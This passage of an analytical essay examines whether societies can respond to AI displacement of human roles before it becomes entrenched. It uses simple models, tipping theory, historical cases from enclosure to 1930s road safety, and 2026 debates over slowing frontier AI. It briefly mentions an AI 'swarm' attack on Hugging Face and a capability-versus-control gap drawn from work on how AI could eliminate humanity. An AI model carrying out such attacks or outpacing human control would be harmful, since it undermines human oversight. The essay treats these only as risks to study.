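Shocks can also make people notice displacement sooner, but this helps little when change is fast. If a scandal alerted the public at 1 point of displacement instead of 5, the upper speed limit would rise from 7.5 points a year to about 8.2. Noticing at the start would raise it only to 8.3. At 15 points a year, people notice within four months anyway, so a shock would help them mainly if it shortened the time they take to respond.

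The entrenchment level matters much more. If dependence on AI lowered *X* from 50 points to 20, a response to a change of 3 points a year would arrive a year late instead of nine years early. Faster change could raise or lower *X*. A bank that dismisses everyone at once loses its fallback sooner than one that stops hiring, but after a three-year displacement most former loan officers are still of working age and could come back, whereas after forty years they have retired.

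The model also counts any response that comes before entrenchment as a success, even though people lose their roles in the meantime. At 3 points a year, displacement has reached 23 points by the time the response arrives, and at 7 points a year it has reached 47. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that such a transition does more harm the faster it happens. They note that some economists have argued this about the "China Shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that put many American manufacturing workers out of work. They also suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. That would lower *X* just when a response was most urgent. They don't measure either effect.

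Alarm may also slow the change itself, an effect the model doesn't include. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If faster growth provokes enough opposition to lower *r*, a society could correct a displacement that at first looked too fast. But blocking local data centres may not lower *r* much, since firms can use models that run elsewhere.

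The hardest part of applying the model is deciding what to measure. The employment gap for young American workers in exposed occupations widened from 15 to 19 per cent in a year. If that gap counted as displacement and kept growing by 4 points a year, it would take nearly eight more years to reach 50 per cent, and a six-year response that began at once would be in time. But the share of American firms using AI was on course to rise by about 8 points a year, and at that speed the response would be a few months late. Neither series measures displacement directly, and METR's time horizon, which tracks capability, is an even worse fit for the model.

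### Critical levels and critical rates

In the small model, entrenchment happens at a certain level, so slower change only postpones it unless somebody responds. Mathematicians have found that some complex systems instead shift suddenly when outside conditions change faster than a critical *rate*. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) distinguishes these from systems that shift when conditions pass a critical *level*, however slowly. A system that is sensitive to the rate of change may have no critical level, in which case it can adjust to any amount of change that comes slowly enough.

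In the simplest case, conditions change at a constant rate, as in *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016). The system follows its moving point of balance if that rate is below a critical value, and otherwise falls too far behind.

An invented example shows how this could apply to oversight of AI. Suppose technology moves ahead by *r* points a year, and regulators close a fifth of the existing gap each year. The gap *G* then changes at a rate of

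*r* − 0.2*G*,

which reaches zero when *G* = 5*r*. At 3 points a year the gap widens for some time and settles at 15. At 15 points a year it heads for 75. If oversight breaks down at any gap above 45, the critical rate is 9 points a year. Below it, regulators stay behind forever but never lose control, however far the technology goes.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them. They note that control has not necessarily failed when the gap widens, because existing safeguards may still leave enough margin, and that a constant gap can be dangerous if it was already too large. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of either AI's capabilities or people's capacity to control them, so nobody can yet calculate the gap for real systems.

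Slowing AI change could prevent the failure altogether if displacement has a critical rate, but if it has a critical level, a slower pace only gives a society more time, which it still has to use. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) finds that both mechanisms can operate in one system and together produce points of no return. Its models describe ecosystems, though, and nobody has shown that parliaments or labour markets behave in the same way. Lost skills and worn-out institutions look more like the result of passing a critical level, while a regulator overwhelmed by new cases looks more like the result of exceeding a critical rate.

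### Whether people learn about harm by waiting or by using AI

In the small model, people learn about a displacement because it grows. Economists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which a society must choose how fast to adopt a technology before knowing whether it is harmful. They make different assumptions about learning, so they disagree about whether speed helps.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can switch to a technology that brings faster growth. The technology may turn out to cause severe harms, which in the paper include mass unemployment and damage to democracy. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. A sector should therefore switch only when the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector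 cannot switch back, and the size of the damage.

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In their main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent and, if there is going to be one, it takes 20 years on average to appear. The odds then fall as

odds after *t* years = ¼ × e^(−*t*/20),

so the chance is still about 13 per cent after 10 years and 8 per cent after 20. A society that adopted the technology everywhere within a decade would have committed itself while much of the doubt remained. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

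Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. In their example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60. More capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful, while most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. The result reverses when the damage is small compared with the benefits. They caution that these conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

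One of those assumptions is that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through real use, and that wider use makes people more likely to find it. His model is the closest economists have come to a formal version of the argument that speed helps.

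A numerical example shows how much it matters whether people can undo adoption. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3 in both. People value the second period at 0.9 times the first. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period, but by the end of that period people know whether AI is harmful.

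| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop if AI proves harmful | −0.2 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = +0.54 | +0.34 |
| People cannot stop | −0.2 | 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 | −0.38 |

Rapid adoption of AI is worthwhile if a society can later stop using it, even though the society expects to lose by it at first, because it learns something it can act on. Otherwise it learns the same thing too late to act. Gans accepts that much of the case for caution returns when adoption is irreversible, although a limited trial can still be worthwhile.

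Developers can sometimes learn about a system's harms before it is widely adopted. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting, and then use the results to decide whether to release it. Such a trial could reveal that a lending model makes bad loans, but it could hardly reveal that banks across the country will stop training loan officers, because that harm arises only when many banks adopt the model.

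Gans's assumption therefore fits displacement better than Acemoglu and Lensman's, at least for harms that appear soon after people start using AI. Waiting would still be better for harms that take a decade to appear. But Gans's case for speed also requires that adopters can reverse their decision, and some adopters give up that option on the first day. A bank that tries out a model learns just as quickly whether it keeps its loan officers or dismisses them first, but if it dismisses them, it has nobody left to take the work back.

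## Checking the method against earlier displacements

In the small model, a society corrects a displacement if its response arrives before the displacement is entrenched. People have lost land, trades and the use of their streets at very different speeds, so past cases are a rough test of that idea. The five cases below are all from Britain and the United States. In several of them, people noticed early and had years to act but lacked the power to do so.

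### English enclosures

From the late Middle Ages, English landowners fenced off open fields and common land, often to replace crops with sheep, which needed far fewer workers. The process took more than four centuries, but people complained about it early. Resilience quotes the Lord Chancellor, John Russell, who in 1483 blamed enclosures for "driving away of tenants", and Thomas More, who wrote in 1516 that sheep had begun to devour human beings. A village could lose its fields within a year or two, so people can notice even a very slow change if it arrives abruptly where they live.

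The economic historian Karl Polanyi used enclosure to argue that governments can protect people by slowing a change they cannot stop. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he wrote that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction, because people who lose one livelihood need time to find another. He credited the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs with slowing enclosure to a pace the country could bear.

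Suppose, for illustration, that enclosure will displace 1,000 families in a county however long it takes, and that the towns can find work for 20 more families a year. If enclosure takes 50 years, 20 families lose their land each year and all of them find work. If it takes ten years, the towns have found work for only 200 families by the end, and the other 800 have neither land nor work.

Many historians have objected that the policy failed. Teng Wen Li, writing in a student research journal, finds that the laws passed between 1489 and 1549 did not prevent further enclosure. Riots had broken out in parts of England by the 1530s, and Kett's Rebellion, a large rising, followed in Norfolk in 1549. Li thinks the laws even encouraged rioters, who felt that the government had approved of their actions. Polanyi answered the general objection by arguing that a trend's eventual success does not prove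 that efforts to slow it had no effect.

That reply is logically sound, but it needs evidence that enclosure went more slowly than it otherwise would have. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landowners enclosed only about 2 per cent of England in the sixteenth century and about 24 per cent in the seventeenth. The slow pace of enclosure in the sixteenth century fits Polanyi's account, but grain prices rose faster than wool prices for much of that century, so landowners also had less reason to switch to sheep.

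The seventeenth century, when enclosure was fast, is harder to fit to Polanyi's claim because it began with some of the most active enforcement against enclosure. *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*, a page by the campaign group The Land Is Ours, quotes historians who describe an active policy against enclosure from about 1607 to 1636 and fines on some 600 people between 1635 and 1638. But a fine could raise money for Charles I, who was ruling without Parliament, while leaving the fences in place. Polanyi's claim remains plausible but unproven.

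Whatever the Crown achieved, later governments gave it up. Parliament approved 1,969 enclosures between 1793 and 1815 alone.

### Weaving and threshing

Textile workers faced a much faster change and resisted it almost at once. The Luddites were skilled workers who broke the machines they blamed for falling pay and lost work. They began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire followed within about a year. Parliament made breaking a knitting frame a capital crime, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

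Handloom weavers lost their trade more gradually. Historians estimate that about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton by hand in 1820, about as many in 1830, and only about 43,000 in 1850. Anyone counting jobs would have seen no decline in the 1820s, although weavers' pay had more than halved since about 1805. Power looms were only part of the reason, because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. The weavers noticed early and asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which it refused in 1808 and again in 1835. Some forty years passed between the first refusal and the near-disappearance of the trade, so lack of time does not explain why no response came.

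The best measurement of resistance to machines comes from farming. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the "Captain Swing" riots, more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking that began in Kent in August 1830. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from the husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Andrew Meikle had invented the machine in 1786, but it spread quickly only after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable.

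Caprettini and Voth located the machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and listings in agricultural surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those with no known machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

That comparison alone could mislead, since a farmer who feared trouble might not buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was harder to grow on heavy clay, so farmers there had less reason to buy machines, whatever the labourers' mood. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more restless before. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the unrest.

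The size of the effect is less certain. The simple comparison implies about 0.4 extra riots per machine and the soil-based method more than six, which is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had appeared in an advertisement, so each machine in the data probably represents several unrecorded ones.

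The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, probably because labourers near the towns could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. That earlier displacement had removed a fallback that would have softened the loss of work to machines. Both results rest on simple comparisons, and Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

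The rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out only a small number. The riots may still have delayed mechanisation. In an earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published version leaves this out. The unrest may also have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote, though most farm labourers did not gain that right until 1884.

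### American telephone operators

Telephone automation was slow across the United States but sudden within individual cities. In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that inventors had produced mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing it in the late 1910s and took most of a century to finish. In most cities, though, customers changed to dial telephones all at once.

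Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measure the effects of these changes by using their different dates, which they found in AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They compared cities before and after the change, mainly 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

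To learn what became of the operators themselves, the researchers had to follow women whose surnames changed when they married, so they matched census records with family trees from a genealogy website. They compared each operator with similar working women in the same city and with operators in cities where AT&T had not yet automated the job. Ten years later, women whose jobs AT&T had automated were less likely to be operators or to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

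Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and food-service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that their wages fell. They think firms found new uses for the available workers, because much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

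The operators once had bargaining power. In April 1919 they went on strike in New England, shut down most of the region's telephone service for six days and won a pay rise. A dial exchange would have kept connecting local calls without them. The best-known protest against dialling came from customers. In 1930 the US Senate voted to remove its new dial telephones because senators did not want to do the operator's work themselves.

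This case shows a weakness in the small model, which would count it simply as a failure because nobody restored the operators' jobs. The operators did lose out, but the next generation of young women found the work they needed. Losing one role matters less if people can take up another with similar pay and standing.

### The China trade shock

American factory workers lost jobs to imports from China within about a decade. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that these imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* puts the share at 59.3 per cent for 2001 to 2019, so the estimate depends heavily on the period and the method. The loss was small relative to the whole American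 labour market, but it fell mainly on towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics.

Workers in those towns knew what was happening long before economists measured it. Gordon Hanson, quoted by Planet Money, said economists had expected an easy adjustment. America created and destroyed millions of jobs every year, so moving a couple of million workers to other industries seemed manageable. Hanson, Autor and Dorn published their first peer-reviewed papers on the subject in 2013. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that the shock had already levelled off in 2010.

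Payroll records later showed that the exposed areas recovered, but their factory workers mostly did not. By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the factory jobs lost there. But Autor and colleagues found that young adults, immigrants, women and graduates filled most of the new jobs, often in low-paid services such as shops and restaurants. Few factory workers switched to other industries. They also became less likely to move away, the opposite of what economists had predicted. As late as 2019, their earnings were still below those of similar workers in less exposed places.

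The most visible response, tariffs on Chinese goods, came in 2018 and 2019, about eight years after the shock levelled off. Autor and colleagues report that the promised factory jobs did not appear and that consumer prices rose. Yet voters in places the tariffs protected became more likely to support President Trump in 2020. Politicians can evidently gain from a response that does not bring the jobs back, so they may have little reason to replace it with a better one.

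The American government could have acted sooner. The terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 let the United States restrict sudden surges of Chinese imports until 2013, and a programme to help workers who lost their jobs to trade had existed since 1962. Presidents used the power to restrict imports only once, for tyres in 2009. Italy could act quickly on ChatGPT because it had a law ready, but a prepared measure helps only if somebody in office wants to use it. American consumers and importers were gaining from cheap goods, and the people who were losing lived in a limited number of places.

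Exposed districts reacted by electing more right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats. Studies of Germany, France and Italy found similar shifts to the right. People who lose their roles may therefore change who governs them without recovering what they lost.

### Why some transitions wait for a new generation

Telephone operators and factory workers fared worse than the young people who came after them. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) offer an explanation in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*. They argue that older workers can move into growing occupations only if the new work uses skills similar to those they already have. Otherwise, the economy adjusts only as young people train for the new work.

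In the United States after 1900, electricity and assembly lines increased demand for factory occupations. Employment in them grew quickly, with older and younger men contributing about equally. After 1980, computers and communications technology increased demand for occupations such as scientists and managers. Wages in these occupations rose fast, but employment did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000, and all of the extra growth came from younger men. Their tasks also differed more from those in the rest of the economy than factory tasks had.

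Polanyi wanted governments to slow the change that took people's livelihoods. Adão and colleagues measure a different kind of slowness, how slowly workers take up the new work, and this kind does harm. In their model, easier movement between occupations reduces the loss from a slow transition by as much as a third. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) apply the findings to AI and warn of greater inequality between generations and slower productivity gains. Nobody yet knows how specialised the new work will be. People can give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which might make some of the new work easy for older workers to learn.

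If adjustment happens as one generation of workers replaces another, the retirement rate roughly limits its speed. With forty-year careers and evenly spread ages, employers who stop hiring can cut half their jobs in twenty years without dismissing anyone.

Handloom weaving lost 82 per cent of its workers in the twenty years after 1830. On the same assumptions, retirement would have accounted for 50 percentage points of that fall. The remaining 32 points represent about 77,000 people who had to leave the trade before they would have retired, or more if newcomers were still joining. Telephone operators' jobs disappeared even faster in any city that switched to dialling.

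Displacement below this limit is easier on the people already in the occupation but harder to notice. Autor and colleagues attribute 56 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment in exposed areas between 2000 and 2019 to fewer young people entering manufacturing. Occupations exposed to AI are also hiring fewer young workers. This does least harm if those young people find equally good work elsewhere, as most young women did after telephone automation.

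### British road traffic

Cars took over streets that people had used for walking, trading and play, but the people they endangered won some protection. Britain had a general speed limit of 20 miles per hour from 1903 until Parliament repealed it for cars in 1930. In 1934 traffic killed 7,343 people, according to Commercial Motor, and in March 1935 a limit of 30 miles per hour came into force in built-up areas.

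The official figures do not support the claim that repeal caused the deaths. Hansard (1934), the record of debates in Parliament, gives 7,305 deaths for 1930, when the old limit still applied, and 6,691 for 1931, the first full year without it. There were only 38 more deaths in 1934 than in 1930. But a junior minister warned MPs against drawing conclusions from 1930 and 1931, because 1930 had been unusually bad. The number of licensed vehicles also fell by about 3 per cent between those two years.

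Drivers had mostly ignored the old speed limit. In Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill*, the transport minister, Oliver Stanley, said they broke it daily without thinking they were doing wrong, since it applied even on empty country roads. He proposed a limit only where a driver was likely to meet a child running into the road or an errand boy on a bicycle. The bill defined these areas mainly by their street lamps, so that drivers could recognise them. It also required new drivers to pass a test, which the motoring organisations promised to fight to the end.

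Stanley doubted that the public had noticed how dangerous the roads were. He told MPs that about 180 people would be injured on them between the start of the debate at half past three and the vote at eleven that night. But campaigners had founded the Pedestrians' Association in 1929, and Commercial Motor describes the bill as a response to public alarm. Some of that alarm rested on a mistake. *Britain's Record List*, a March 1934 report in Papers Past, called the 7,202 deaths of 1933 the highest ever recorded, although the official figure for 1930 was higher.

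Parliament then acted quickly. Hansard records that Stanley presented the bill on 26 March 1934, and the BBC's *How did the UK get the 30mph limit?* dates the start of the new limit to 18 March 1935, less than a year later. The response took about six years if counted from the founding of the Pedestrians' Association. MPs could act without being sure they were right because they treated the limit as an experiment. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) describes a committee debate about whether the limit should expire after a few years.

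Enforcement probably accounted for much of the fall in deaths. Crooked Timber, an academic blog, reports that unmarked police cars pursued speeding drivers, courts issued more than 75,000 fines in the first full year, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent. In Papers Past (1936), Stanley's successor, Leslie Hore-Belisha, presents the results as conclusive proof that controlling speed works. They are weaker evidence than that, because driving tests and new pedestrian crossings were introduced at about the same time. But he also reported that deaths had fallen by twice the percentage that injuries had, as would happen if collisions were slower.

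The campaigners had an advantage because most voters faced the danger on the roads and few had to give anything up. Barely a tenth of households owned a car, according to Crooked Timber, and about 70 per cent of the people killed in 1934 were walking or cycling. Nearly all adults could vote by then. Stanley also told MPs that they could support the bill without betraying their parties. A similar campaign would have been harder thirty years later, when many more voters drove.

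By 1934 nobody could have removed cars from Britain. Parliament did not try to, but it did change how people drove them in towns. Some uses of a technology can therefore still be changed after the technology is entrenched. Similarly, a government that could not take AI away from banks might still be able to make them keep staff who can overrule it.

### Comparing the five cases

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Somebody noticed and recorded each change, so the cases cannot show how often slow displacement goes unnoticed. A different selection would also change the balance of success and failure. The Montreal Protocol, for example, would add another clear correction.

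People remained necessary to the economy in all five cases. Farmers who bought threshing machines still needed labourers at harvest, and offices hired young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators. Threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns, which suggests how much the availability of other work can soften a displacement. If AI could also do the jobs that displaced people would move into, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, these recoveries would be a poor guide to what would follow.

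Resistance was also different from correction. Rioters destroyed hundreds of machines but won no legal protection, and pedestrians obtained a speed limit without rioting. The last column of the table therefore records only whether a response changed the outcome in time.

| Case | Speed | Who noticed | Resistance | Response | Correction before entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures | More than four centuries, but abrupt in each village | Officials by 1483 | Riots, Kett's Rebellion | Laws from 1489, fines in the 1630s | Perhaps slowed, not stopped |
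| Weaving and threshing | Two to four decades | Workers, almost at once | Petitions, machine-breaking | Troops and executions, no minimum wage | No |
| Telephone operators | Decades nationally, usually all at once in a city | Operators and customers | Little that could stop the change | New kinds of work for later cohorts | No for operators; later cohorts found other work |
| China trade shock | About ten years | Workers early, economists by 2013 | Votes for right-wing candidates | Tariffs in 2018–19 | No |
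| Road traffic | Several decades | Pedestrians' campaigners by 1929 | Campaigning | New speed limit within a year of the bill | Yes for speed in towns, though cars remained |

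## Choosing whether to slow the change, speed up the response or keep it reversible

Britain's 1935 speed limit came decades after the first cars but probably still saved lives, because Parliament could change how people drove in towns. A society that expects to respond too late to AI can try to slow the change, prepare its response in advance, notice the change sooner or make it easier to undo. In the small model, these remedies alter the growth rate, the response time, the moment of noticing and the level of entrenchment, respectively. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about slowing the change.

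### What a slower frontier would buy

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The blogger Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. The letter was therefore partly about response time, since a government that already has the tools to slow AI can use them sooner.

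In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for companies to slow down. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making models safe.

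Gaining an extra year or two would take a less drastic slowdown than it might seem. In the earlier example, where the warning shot comes six doublings before entrenchment, returning to the average pace since 2019 would add 18 months, which is in the middle of Amodei's range.

Those months would help a response that would otherwise be slightly late. One year is about as long as California's SB 53 took from introduction to entry into force, and two years would cover the 22 months that New York's RAISE Act needs. But two years is less than a third of the 80 months between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the start of its main duties. If a law like that were going to take effect four years after entrenchment, a two-year delay in entrenchment would still leave it two years late.

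Slowing the development of frontier models slows gains in capability, but displacement also depends on how widely AI is used. A bank whose model can already assess loans could dismiss its loan officers without waiting for a better one. The share of American firms using AI was rising by about 8 percentage points a year in 2026, and much of that rise could continue for years with existing models. Slowing development would therefore give more protection to people whose work AI cannot yet do.

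In his November sequel, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws instead. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes one of them, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could begin developing its own successor. Four to six of these waits would add up to a year's delay, but only if each one delayed the next model by its full length. Researchers could use older models in the meantime, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

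The American government may not need new tools to start slowing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it could order companies to slow down with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective. The government already held models back in 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause, would cover internal models too.

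### The case against slowing down

Most opponents of a slowdown first cite competition with China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Companies also worry about falling behind one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers broadly agree a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

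ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones. A one-year American halt would more than erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their present speed. But part of that speed comes from training on the output of American models and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies gave them less to copy, they would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on computing power or automated research would remove a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it, and that holding back releases might not reduce the lead at all.

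Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes a more relaxed view because it estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. But it discusses safety rules, which impose only a small burden. A deliberate delay that long could use up the whole lead.

An agreement with China would remove much of this worry, but each side would have to check that the other was keeping to it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Amodei's evaluators could tell the difference from inside, if companies let them see enough. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators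 have so far had less access than promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a two-year delay. Delaying all AI is a poor way to protect loan officers, since a rule about lending could protect them without slowing medical research.

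Other critics doubt the motives behind the call for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies more than established ones, and objects that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. These concerns are a reason to examine how the rules treat small developers and who chooses and pays the evaluators, but they don't settle whether a slowdown would work, because a company can profit from a sound policy. Some critics want much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that people could not control.

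Finally, people might pay less attention to a slower change. In the small model, they notice a displacement of 1.5 points a year but miss it at half that speed. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, expected even rapid progress to build up month by month. "There won't be one day when we realize 'Oh, my God,'" he says in an interview that Gardels (2026) quotes in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. The risk of slowing AI until people stop noticing it is small at the speeds of 2026, though, because AI use among American firms would have to grow about eight times more slowly to fall below the model's threshold for noticing. Gardels also thinks, as his title suggests, that company leaders who admit the danger make the public more anxious, so a campaign to slow AI could itself draw attention to it.

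A slowdown could fail unnoticed if companies released models less often but kept improving unreleased ones, while employers replaced staff with models already on sale. The public would see a calmer industry and might relax. Checking whether a slowdown had worked would require figures on internal research and hiring, because release dates alone could mislead.

### Deciding in advance

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. One way to work around this slowness is to debate rules before they are needed. Suppose a law required every bank to handle one loan application in five by hand once AI systems decided 30 per cent of the country's applications. Legislators would vote before most banks had much to lose. The requirement would later take effect automatically, shortening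 the response time without rushing the debate.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public register of such plans. An authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file their planned response to each, the threshold that would trigger it and the resources they would use. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its threshold was reached. Comparing the plans could reveal, for instance, that two agencies each expected the other to act first. Mengesha has not tested the register, and the paper's scenarios are mostly about disasters, but a government could add one in which a whole profession stops training beginners.

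A threshold can raise a false alarm or miss real displacement. Suppose a statistical office checks one every three months, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, independent of the others. Over five years there are 20 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Each false alarm makes it easier for opponents to get the rule repealed. If the law waited for two alarms in a row, the chance would fall below 5 per cent, but the response would start three months later, which matters little when displacement takes decades but a great deal when it takes two years.

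Companies have reasons to dislike fixed thresholds. According to Mengesha, vague commitments leave managers free to react to competitors and give them more bargaining power with regulators. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern consistent with this in 21 public Microsoft documents about AI agents. Of 16 topics, risk thresholds had the most relevant passages, 25 out of 142. But commitments to red lines fixed in advance, duties to shut a system down and compensation for people it had harmed were weaker, and these are areas where commitments might conflict with commercial interests. The study covered only what Microsoft publishes, and one company cannot represent the industry.

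Competition can weaken a safety threshold, as Anthropic's policy shows. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mengesha describes a related clause that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

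A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the condition for pausing would seldom be met, especially in a close race, when a pause would matter most. Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI predicts this behaviour. Anthropic did delay a model that November, so it can still choose to wait, but such a choice is weaker than a pledge because nobody else can plan around it.

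A law that bound every competitor would remove the excuse that a rival might not stop. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei himself now says people should not rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But legislators can give way too, as when the EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado replaced its AI Act before either took effect. If a prepared response were failing, someone would probably redefine the threshold as it approached, or move the date.

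### Noticing sooner

If displacement is too gradual for people to notice from memory, a government could track it by publishing each year how many beginners each occupation hired, how many decisions about benefits or loans a person had the power to overturn, and how well staff worked with the AI switched off.

In related work, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* for judging how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It collects indicators under three headings.

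| Heading | What it measures | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that expose a society to harm | How far the country relies on digital services |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | The number of cybersecurity specialists |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists |

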